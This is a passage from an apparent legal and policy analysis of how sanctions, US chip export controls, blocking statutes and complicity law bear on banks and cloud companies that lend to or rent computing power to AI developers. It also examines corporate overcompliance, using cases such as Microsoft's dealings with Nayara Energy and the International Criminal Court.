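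Washington's case is stronger if the buyer accepted conditions when it bought the product. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences for some advanced chips going to China. According to the Federal Register, the exporter must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, adds that the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep prohibited users from renting the chips. A buyer that accepts these terms can hardly claim it had no notice. This justification is much weaker for a company that bought the chips second-hand, years before the United States wrote the condition.

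Ownership of the data centre matters too. In May 2026 the bureau restated that its 2023 licence requirement covers companies with a Chinese parent, even if they are in Singapore or Malaysia (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). Six months later the remote-access rule claimed control over some of those rentals.

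The November 2026 rule applies even in countries closely allied with the United States. Tan reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. That number of chips is about 45 times the rule's threshold. If the arrangement is still running, it would need an American licence, whether or not Japanese law restricts it.

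The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence to import chips that Amazon can import there without one, though Amazon still needs a licence for large rentals to Chinese customers. Singapore's government did not challenge the American claim of jurisdiction in its first response. It said it was studying the rule and discussing with Washington how to give its companies "trusted access", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

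Washington can also penalise the host country. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may restrict imports from them or require more licences, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). That threat resembles a secondary sanction against U and gives U a reason to pass its own rule.

### Europe's law against obeying

Some governments forbid their companies to obey foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, prohibits European companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 and added renewed American sanctions on Iran to it in 2018. The statute also bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on the listed laws and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the American law can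 ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) is the court case closest to a cloud company's situation. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, relied on the German company Telekom for the phone lines and internet connections its German offices needed to do business. In November 2018 the United States put Bank Melli back under secondary sanctions, and Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts within days, before their term was up. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the blocking statute.

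The Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company may normally cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it cancelled to comply with a listed American law, it must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a court may annul the cancellation. The court must first check that annulment would not burden the company disproportionately to the statute's purpose, considering how likely the American penalties are and how much they would cost. The court must also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply, which Telekom had not done.

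This proportionality test helps the companies with the most to lose in the United States, which are often those best able to provide the service. European penalties are also small by comparison. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the statute is €500,000.

The statute protects AI developers in S only if S is Iran or Cuba, because the annex covers only American laws about those two countries. A European cloud company would not breach the statute by dropping a Chinese customer to comply with the remote-access rule, or a Russian one for fear of secondary sanctions. The Commission could change this by adding laws to the annex.

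### China's laws against obeying

Chinese law has a wider scope. In January 2021 the commerce ministry issued rules that let it forbid people and companies in China to comply with foreign laws that improperly restrict their trade with third countries. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, bars any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign states' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those who suffer losses can sue in a Chinese court. The article is not limited to companies in China, so a Malaysian data centre that cut off a Chinese developer might be sued. The government can also put foreign companies on a sanctions list and freeze their assets in China.

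China added regulations on "improper foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction" in 2026. *Navigating Through The Gordian Knot* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Llinks Law Offices, warns that one country may now require what another forbids, with no common court to decide between them, and that companies from third countries are also exposed. It adds that an October 2026 announcement on technology controls extended the conflict to research partnerships and the deployment of computing power.

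Rules on investment followed on 1 December. They let the government bar foreign companies that harm Chinese investors' rights from investing in China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Капитал с поднебесной защитой* (2026). A cloud company that forced out a Chinese shareholder to satisfy an American licensing officer might fall under these rules. On 30 November, the US government had warned businesses about China's new laws. China's commerce ministry replied that the laws are defensive and that American sanctions are the real source of risk, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

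### The affiliates rule and rare earths

A dispute over an American rule on subsidiaries led to retaliation in kind. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, even if those companies are not listed themselves. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military users, and by some people whose assets the Treasury has frozen. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the bureau modelled its ownership test on the Treasury's 50 percent rule and that American companies are exempt.

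Suppose a Chinese developer on the Entity List owns 60 per cent of a cloud company in U. Before the rule, a supplier could treat the subsidiary as a separate company for Entity List purposes. Under the rule, the supplier would need the same licence to sell to the subsidiary as to the parent. This changed little for the most advanced chips, which already required a licence because the subsidiary's parent was Chinese. It mattered more for ordinary servers, software and testing equipment.

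China responded on 9 October with export controls on rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. It was also reacting to American tariffs, Tan notes. One rule copied the American method of controlling products after they leave the country. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, by Tan's figure, so it can disrupt foreign factories much as the United States can with chips.

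The two governments reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions in exchange, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Shortly before that year was up, they extended the truce by two months, and the bureau then published a rule that keeps the affiliates rule suspended through 10 January 2027. The affiliates rule will return unchanged after that date unless the bureau acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

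The bureau released the remote-access rule a week after that extension. China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the understandings between the two countries and called it "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Whether a subsidiary owned by listed companies falls under the affiliates rule in January therefore depends largely on factors other than its own conduct.

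### The data centre in U

The cloud company from state T rents 1,000 H100 chips located in state U to a developer in state S. T and U have no sanctions of their own, and the developer pays in dollars.

If the developer is only on the Entity List, the payment is not a violation merely because it passes through New York, though General Prohibition Ten may still apply if the rental breaks export rules. If the Treasury has frozen the developer's assets, the New York bank must block the money. If the cloud company hides the customer's name to get the payment through, prosecutors could charge it as they charged BNP Paribas. The company can avoid that risk by taking payment in euros through banks outside the United States.

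Changing the currency does not remove the risk of secondary sanctions. If the developer is Sberbank, the bank that handles the rent in euros risks losing its dollar account, and the cloud company risks being sanctioned itself. Either may refuse the business even though T and U allow it. If the developer is only on the Entity List, the 2023 order does not apply to the bank.

The currency doesn't affect the remote-access rule either. If the developer is headquartered in China, the rental is above the threshold. Replacing the H100s with Huawei's Ascend chips might not help, because the bureau warned in May 2025 that using them risks violating American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

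If the company ends the rental to satisfy the United States, the Chinese developer might sue it in China under Article 12. A Chinese court could order compensation, but the money would be hard to collect from a company with no property or customers there. A cloud company with offices in Shanghai would have to weigh paying compensation against losing its supply of American chips. No court has power over both governments to settle which law the company should obey.

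## Can lenders and suppliers be liable when no sanction applies?

If T and U have no sanctions on a developer in S, and the deal involves no dollars or American chips, the bank in T may lend to the developer and the cloud company may rent it servers. Both could still face prosecution or a claim for damages if the developer takes part in atrocities such as torture or mass killing. Since 1945 courts have applied some rules of international law directly to individuals, including business people who helped others commit war crimes or crimes against humanity. It is no defence that their own country's law allowed what they did. But two early judgments, one on a supplier and one on a lender, reached opposite results.

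### Poison gas and bank loans

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that sold Zyklon B, the pesticide the SS used to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. *The Zyklon B Case*, a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, records that the firm took the orders while another company made the gas and shipped it directly. The prosecution said nearly two tons a month were going to Auschwitz by early 1944. It charged the men with supplying the gas "well knowing" how it was used, in breach of Article 46 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which protects the lives of people under occupation.

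Bruno Tesch, the owner, denied knowing that anyone used the gas on people. His lawyer argued that supplying a product with a legitimate use, in this case killing lice, could not be a war crime. The prosecution relied on the firm's former staff. A bookkeeper described a travel report in which Tesch proposed using the gas on Jews as on vermin and offered to train SS men. A stenographer said Tesch told her in 1942 that the gas was being used on human beings.

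The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death and acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. It gave no reasons, but the judge advocate, who was the court's legal adviser, had told it that knowledge alone could not make Drosihn guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries.

Three years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg came to a different conclusion about a banker, Karl Rasche, in the Ministries Case. Rasche was the spokesman of Dresdner Bank's management board, and the bank had lent very large sums to SS businesses that used concentration-camp labour and to bodies that carried out the Nazi resettlement programme. In its opening, the prosecution accused him of procuring the credit for the SS (Nuremberg Military Tribunal, 1948).

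The judgment on Rasche appears in *Book of Authorities for General Ojdanic's Appeal Brief* (2009), which the Serbian general's lawyers filed at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (the ICTY). The judges found it "inconceivable" that Rasche did not know how the borrowers would use the money. But they compared a bank that lends with that knowledge to a merchant who sells materials for a house, knowing that the owner will use the house for something unlawful. Such loans might deserve moral condemnation, but the judges were not prepared to say that they violated international law. They acquitted him on that count but convicted him on others, for plunder and membership of the SS.

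Closeness to the crime better explains why one man went free and the other two did not than the comparison with a merchant does, because Tesch was a merchant and was still convicted. The gas itself killed people, whereas the SS businesses decided how to spend the loans. But that reasoning would not protect a banker who knowingly financed a gas chamber.

Computing power could fall on either side. A cluster that the developer uses for many projects resembles a general loan. A server running the model that S's police use to choose whom to arrest is closer to the gas, because the crime depends directly on it.

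### Knowledge or purpose

The ICTY later held that a person who gives practical help with a substantial effect on a crime is guilty if he knows that the help assists it, even if he does not want the crime to happen. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, who had sent aid to Bosnian Serb forces. They newly required proof that he had specifically directed the aid towards the crimes and not just towards the war effort. Less than a year later, a different appeals panel rejected that requirement in the case for which General Ojdanić's lawyers had filed the Rasche judgment.

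The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court is stricter about the helper's state of mind. Article 25 covers someone who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Lawyers disagree about whether a supplier who wants only the profit can have that purpose. The court can try a banker but not a bank, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

Suppose S's police use the developer's model to find members of a banned religion, whom they torture, and managers at the bank and the cloud company know this. The table shows how much the two companies' liability would depend on the test a court chose.

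| What the firm does | If knowledge is enough | If managers must act in order to help the crime |
|---|---|---|
| The bank lends money for salaries | Probably not guilty, because the link to the torture is weak | Not guilty |
| The bank lends money to build the police system | Probably guilty, unless the court follows the Rasche judgment | Probably not guilty if they wanted only the interest |
| The cloud company runs the police system on its servers | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty if they wanted only the rent |
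| The cloud company's engineers adapt the system to find believers | Guilty | Possibly guilty, since the work itself is evidence of purpose |

### Suing in American courts

Companies have faced damages suits from victims more often than prosecutions, and for decades victims preferred to sue in American federal courts. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives these courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations".

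In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), about 6,000 foreigners used the statute to sue a Jordanian bank over attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories. They alleged that the bank had moved money for the groups responsible, partly through its New York branch. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that plaintiffs could not sue foreign corporations under the statute unless Congress allowed it. The majority was concerned about foreign relations, and Jordan's government had objected to the case. The Court did not decide whether international law binds corporations, but its judgment means that plaintiffs cannot sue the bank in T under this statute.

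*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a different law, the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act of 2016, which makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to certain acts of terrorism. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew in general that the group was among their users, but they had treated it like any other user and had no particular link to the attack. The Court said that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong, and that a weaker link to the attack requires stronger proof of deliberate help.

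A company that sells small amounts of cloud storage to millions of customers could use the same argument. It would be less convincing from a company that reserves 1,000 chips for one developer, negotiates the contract and sends engineers to keep the training running. The Court allowed for such cases, saying that routine services might still create liability if a provider offered them in an unusual way. The 2016 Act applies only if a foreign organisation that the United States has designated as terrorist was behind the attack, so it would rarely cover an AI developer.

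The case most similar to selling AI to a government ended on 23 June 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, had sued the American networking equipment maker Cisco in 2011. They alleged that its engineers in California had designed much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find believers and torture them. They also alleged that Cisco had marketed its products in China as useful for the campaign against the movement. Cisco called the allegations unfounded. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, points out that Commerce Department rules permitted the sales.

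In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled against plaintiffs who alleged that Cisco had helped China pursue Falun Gong. An appeals court had let the suit proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Cisco gave essential technical help while aware of the likely abuses, as AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* reports. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority held that only Congress, not the federal courts, can create new rights to sue for violations of international law, so there is no liability under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 for helping with such violations. It kept only three long-recognized exceptions: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. By eight votes to one, the Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991,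 which lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" them to torture, does not cover those who assist.

The Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, or whether international law forbade it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her dissent that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding each of the seven abuses in the complaint. International law may well forbid a technology supplier to help torturers, but victims can no longer use the 1789 statute to enforce that rule. David Scheffer, who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling prevents any effective examination of such claims under federal law.

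### The verdict against BNP Paribas

Sudanese refugees in the United States used ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, which does not depend on the 1789 statute, to sue BNP Paribas. The bank had pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions. In October 2025 a New York jury found it liable for helping Sudan's government commit abuses between 1997 and 2011, and awarded three plaintiffs about $20.75 million. In January 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026).

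Hon (2026), in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, explains that the court applied Swiss law because the bank's Geneva branch had carried out the transactions. Article 50 of the Swiss Code of Obligations makes accomplices liable for damage together with the people who caused it. The bank's liability did not depend on any international rule or on the American sanctions it had broken.

BNP Paribas argues in *Sudan Litigation* (2025) that Swiss and European sanctions banned help with importing weapons into Sudan but left trade in goods such as cotton, oil and grain lawful to spare civilians. The bank says it never financed weapons and denies that routine banking caused the plaintiffs' injuries. It also complains that the judge kept the jury from hearing evidence that the transactions were lawful. According to Hon, the bank also argues on appeal that it cannot be liable where the Sudanese government could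 not be held liable in Switzerland.

The argument about sanctions matters most for lenders whose loans are not banned. If T's legislature forbids loans for chips but not other loans, a bank can reasonably say that its government weighed the risks and chose to allow the rest. But a government that doesn't ban a payment has not usually given permission to help with a killing. A hardware shop may sell knives, for example, but the seller can be an accomplice if he hands one to a man who has just said whom he will stab. The bank's liability therefore depends on whether the government meant to approve such loans or merely didn't forbid them, and on how much the bank knew.

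In May 2026 the governments of Switzerland and the United States filed briefs supporting the bank. ECCHR, a human-rights law centre in Berlin, and several other groups filed one for the plaintiffs. The appeal was still undecided on 30 August, when the bank announced that it would soon submit its reply (BNP Paribas (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026) describes the three claims as a test for thousands of others, although the bank notes that the judge intends to try the others individually. The verdict is weak authority for now, because it comes from one jury and both governments support the appeal. If it stands, a bank could owe damages in New York for payments that were not banned in the country where it made them.

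In August the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Deutsche Bank by the families of three people killed by the Islamic State. The families accused the bank of facilitating the group's finances, but they had not sufficiently alleged that it took part in a human-trafficking venture, according to Law360's *Deutsche Bank Beats 2nd Circ. Case Over IS Banking Claims*.

### Lafarge in Syria

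French courts can convict companies as well as people. On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted the cement maker Lafarge and eight individuals of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), who work for two organisations that campaigned on the case, report in *An unprecedented verdict* that the company paid €5.5 million to armed groups, including the Islamic State, in 2013 and 2014 to keep its Syrian factory running.

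The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum for that offence, and jailed its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, for six years. Lafarge received a separate customs fine of €4.57 million for the sanctions violations. The company and its co-defendants have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026).

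Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria* reports that the defendants claimed not to have known about the groups' terrorist activities. French law, which also implements the Terrorist Financing Convention, punishes anyone who provides funds knowing that the recipients intend to use them for terrorism, so a commercial motive is no defence.

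This judgment is a limited precedent for lenders that no sanction binds, because Lafarge had broken sanctions. A second French investigation, into whether the company was complicit in crimes against humanity, is more relevant. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice need only know that others are committing such crimes and assist them. It treated the wish to continue doing business as a motive, which does not affect guilt. Rasche might have lost under that rule. But the court was deciding whether investigators could pursue the charge, and no court has yet tested the evidence at trial.

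### The UN Guiding Principles

A softer standard applies to companies long before they become accomplices. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies "should" respect human rights wherever they operate. The document itself states that it creates no new obligations in international law. Its Principle 13 covers both harm that a company causes or contributes to and harm directly linked to its products or services through a business relationship. What the company should do depends on which it is:

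- If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to compensate the victims.
- If the harm is only linked to its services, it should use its influence over the customer to prevent or reduce it, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

Courts ask whether a firm helped someone commit a crime. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should look for risks in advance, keep checking for them and tell the public what it has done about them. A cloud company that rents out chips for a police surveillance model should therefore ask who will use the model, even if no law requires it to.

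The Thun Group, a group of large banks, argued in a 2017 paper that banks would not generally contribute to harm through their clients' operations. John Ruggie, who had drafted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, objected. The UN human rights office advised that a bank could contribute to harm, for instance by financing a project without requiring safeguards that it knew were necessary. It added that a bank that knows of a continuing harm and does nothing for long enough may move from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

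Some countries have turned parts of this standard into binding law, but these laws mostly cover a company's suppliers, not its customers. France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law requires large companies to look for abuses at their subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers. The EU's 2024 due diligence directive, which the EU has since narrowed, also covers some businesses that distribute, transport or store a company's products for it. A developer that borrows money or rents chips does none of these things for its lender or cloud provider.

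### When the home state is responsible

Victims, or a state that suffers harm, might blame the government of T instead of the bank. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility make this difficult. A state is responsible for its own organs and for bodies that exercise governmental authority. Under Article 8, it is also responsible for the conduct of private persons when they carry out that conduct on its instructions or under its direction or control.

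The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a demanding version of this test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the Court would not attribute their abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. The Court confirmed the test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

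A government normally has far less control over a cloud company than the United States had over the contras. T may incorporate the company, tax it and inspect its data centres without directing it to accept a particular customer. Under the Commission's commentary, T's ownership of the company would not by itself make the company's acts attributable to T. The position would change if T's defence ministry told the company to host a model for S's army.

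Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state in a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would be wrongful for it too. The commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the act. The article does not cover an ordinary cloud rental to a private developer, because neither the cloud company nor the developer is a state.

Government support for a private deal, unlike the deal itself, is the state's own act. If T guarantees the bank's loan to S's interior ministry, or licenses an export, T itself has acted. In 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ partly over its licences for arms exports to Israel. The Court declined to order emergency measures but reminded all states of their obligations on arms transfers to parties to an armed conflict. A government that licenses large computing rentals, as the United States now does, may therefore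 find it harder to treat them as purely private business.

States also have some duties to stop private conduct that is not attributable to them. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it had not committed the genocide itself. That duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, and it requires the state to use the means reasonably available. If S's government were using a developer's model to plan a genocide, T would probably have to stop its cloud company from running the model, without waiting for the Security Council. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the Court said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This could require U to act if the developer launched destructive cyberattacks from the rented servers.

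### Dangerous work that is not yet a crime

Most of the developers that governments now worry about have not taken part in an atrocity, but they may be building models that could help someone make a biological weapon or that the developers cannot reliably control. A lender can be complicit only in a crime, and no general rule of international law makes it a crime to train a risky model. A bank that lends money for a training run is therefore not an accomplice, even if it knows the risk, unless the work already falls under a weapons treaty or a terrorism law.

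Complicity law could begin to apply partway through a contract. A five-year rental may be harmless when the cloud company signs it but become assistance in the third year, once the company learns that the police are using the model to choose victims. Each further month of service then strengthens the case against the company. A lender that has already paid out the whole loan is in a better position, because it gave its help before it knew.

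Foreign sanctions can affect a lender's or supplier's liability even where they do not bind it. A bank in T had no duty to obey the US Treasury's listing of SenseTime and was free to doubt the allegation behind it. But if a court later found the allegation true, the bank would struggle to claim that it had not been warned.

Liability also comes slowly. The BNP Paribas verdict came 28 years after the earliest conduct it covered, and the case against Cisco lasted 15 years without reaching a trial. A government that wants to stop a training run this year would have to forbid the loan or the rental directly.

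## What do banks and cloud companies do in practice?

Some firms stop serving a customer long before any law requires it, while others continue for as long as they can. A firm's sales in the sanctioning countries seem to predict its choice better than the wording of the rules does. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses shipping records from major neutral countries to track firms' exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Firms headquartered in sanctioning countries shipped fewer sanctioned products, while neutral-country firms shipped more. Among the neutral-country firms, those that sold most to the sanctioning countries complied most, and those that mainly bought their inputs there rerouted sanctioned products to Russia.

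A data centre in U that buys American chips and rents them to Chinese developers looks more like the second kind of firm. It depends on the United States for supplies but not for customers, so it has little reason to refuse to serve a listed developer until its chip supply is at risk.

### Refusing lawful business

A firm overcomplies when it avoids business that the law permits, because it has either weighed the risk or misread the rules. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (Gordon, 2025) gives examples of both. An American payments company names thirty "sanctioned" countries and regions in its terms of service, but American sanctions would forbid its services in only seven of them. One of the others is Ethiopia, a country of about 120 million people where the US Treasury has listed three individuals and two entities.

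While Xiaomi and others were on the American list of Chinese military companies, some American and foreign firms ended business with them that the securities ban did not cover.

Banks were cautious about Iran because they had weighed the risks. In May 2016 John Kerry, the US secretary of state, met large European banks to encourage them to do business there under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but few agreed. American agencies had collected more than $15 billion in penalties from banks in the preceding years, and some settlements barred the banks from taking on high-risk business. A bank that had followed Kerry's advice would have had to leave Iran again after the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

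Refusing is also easier for the people who decide. A bank that accepts a customer with links to a sanctioned place has to investigate the customer, screen the customer's payments, and answer questions from regulators and the larger banks that clear the bank's dollars. The manager who approves the customer takes the blame if something goes wrong and gains little if nothing does. An unlisted AI start-up in S could lose its bank account simply because it is too small to justify the work.

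Loan contracts spread the caution to other firms. According to Gordon, lenders often forbid borrowers to use the money for any business involving a sanctions target, even where the business is legal, and most borrowers must accept the clause or go without the loan. If the cloud company from T borrowed on such terms to buy its chips, it could breach its loan agreement by renting them to a sanctioned developer, although neither T nor U forbids the rental.

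The frequency of overcompliance is harder to establish. Alena Douhan, the UN special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, issued guidance in June 2022 asking companies to avoid overcompliance that harms human rights. That September she told the General Assembly that overcompliance was a "widespread practice on a global scale". She drew on information from governments, companies and other organisations. Such information can show that many cases exist, but not what share of lawful transactions firms refuse. Her mandate is contested, since Western governments voted against creating it.

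The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, looked at a smaller group in 2021. All nine aid organisations it interviewed about Venezuela said banks had closed their accounts or delayed or rejected payments because of sanctions. But Treasury officials told the auditors that banks cause similar delays in all high-risk countries, including those without American sanctions, because of rules on money laundering and terrorist finance. Some of what looks like overcompliance with sanctions may therefore be ordinary caution about high-risk countries.

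Lending to Russia after 2014 is better evidence, because it allows a comparison between currencies. The 2014 American and European sanctions restricted lending to particular Russian companies but did not single out any currency. The dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on Russia fell from 65 per cent in 2014 to 25 per cent in 2021, while the euro's share rose from 20 to 45 per cent. All the growth in euro lending went to Russian firms that were not under sanctions, so borrowers were not using euros to evade the rules. Banks apparently preferred to make lawful loans in a currency that exposed them to fewer American investigations.

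Technology companies also set their own limits. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped offering its models to companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. No sanction required this, and Anthropic cited security risks, so the policy is more a private sanction than a mistake about the law.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU added Nayara to its asset-freeze list. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their email and Teams.

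Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. It said Microsoft had, without warning, cut it off from its own data and products it had fully paid for. It also argued that Microsoft was relying on its own reading of European sanctions, since neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within two days. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing with the EU how to keep the service running.

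Whether Microsoft had to suspend the services depends on facts that neither company made public. EU sanctions would probably have applied if an Irish subsidiary supplied the services or a data centre in Dublin hosted them, but not if an Indian subsidiary served Nayara wholly from India. Even if the sanctions applied, Microsoft could have argued that email is not an "economic resource".

If European law applied, Microsoft may have broken it by restoring the services without a permit; otherwise, the suspension was overcompliance. A refinery with thousands of employees lost its email for about a week because of a supplier's decision, and got it back before any judge had ruled on the law.

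Some Indian banks were cautious too. According to press reports that August, State Bank of India, which the Indian government controls, stopped processing Nayara's foreign-currency transactions for fear of sanctions. India does not recognise the EU's listing, but the bank has branches in Europe and needs access to foreign currencies.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 the United States froze the assets of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The presidential order also barred Americans from providing services to him. In May, journalists citing court staff reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked, although no British law required that.

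Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft kept serving the institution and only Khan lost his account. They do not make clear whether Microsoft disconnected him itself or the court did so after talking to Microsoft.

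Microsoft's legal position was much simpler here than in the Nayara case. As an American company, it had to stop providing services to Khan. The United States had not listed the court, so a strict reading of the order did not require Microsoft to cut it off entirely, but Microsoft would have had to make sure that its services to the court did not benefit Khan.

Microsoft still lost a customer over the dispute. In October 2025 the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package based on open-source programs. A developer in S that expects sanctions likewise has good reason to avoid American cloud companies before its government has any dispute with the United States. Doing so would leave fewer firms through which a later sanction could affect it.

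### Foreign banks after December 2023

The American order of December 2023, which threatened to cut off the dollar accounts of banks that served Russia's war industry, is the best test of threats against foreign banks. Turkish banks reacted within weeks. Cyprus Mail (2024) carried a Reuters report, based on seven sources, that payments for Turkish exports and Russian crude oil had slowed or stopped. Some of this was overcompliance, since the order did not explicitly target energy and Washington wanted Russian oil to keep flowing. According to ThePrint, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo was pleased with the more cautious approach and said he had seen a significant difference in financial flows.

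Turkish exports to Russia fell by 28.3 per cent year on year in the first half of 2024, to $4.16 billion, according to Turkish statistics in Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*. This comparison cannot separate the order's effect from other causes, such as a weaker rouble or Turkey's own limits on the transit of sanctioned goods, but the timing and the payment reports suggest that the order explains a good part of the fall.

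Payment trouble was as bad in China, but trade fell much less. BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that by the spring three large state banks were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms and asking others for extensive documents. Many banks refused even payments in yuan. But The Moscow Times (2024) cited banking sources who said that payments in "priority areas" still went through smoothly, and that the trouble affected small businesses and consumer goods more than Chinese technology exporters. Russia's imports from China fell by little more than 1 per cent in the first half of the year.

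From May 2024, Russian companies turned to smaller Chinese banks, and trade began to recover in the second half of the year, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. In Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*, Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called this a "burner bank strategy". China concentrates its Russian business in small institutions that don't need dollars, so the United States can do little to them, and losing one would not damage the Chinese economy. In July 2025 the EU banned dealings with two such banks, both in Chinese towns near the Russian border.

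Trade between China and Russia grew by 1.9 per cent in 2024, down from 26 per cent in 2023, according to The Kyiv Independent's *China’s support for Russia falls short in replacing Western materials, media reports*. Growth would probably have slowed anyway after two very fast years, so the difference overstates the effect of the order. Russia's imports from all countries fell by about 8 per cent in the first eight months of 2024, but *Russia’s weak spot* (2024), a commentary from the Polish research centre OSW, did not find a significant change in Russian trade. Interruptions typically lasted a few months, until companies found new ways to pay, and smaller firms suffered most, according to the summary of the research in bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*.

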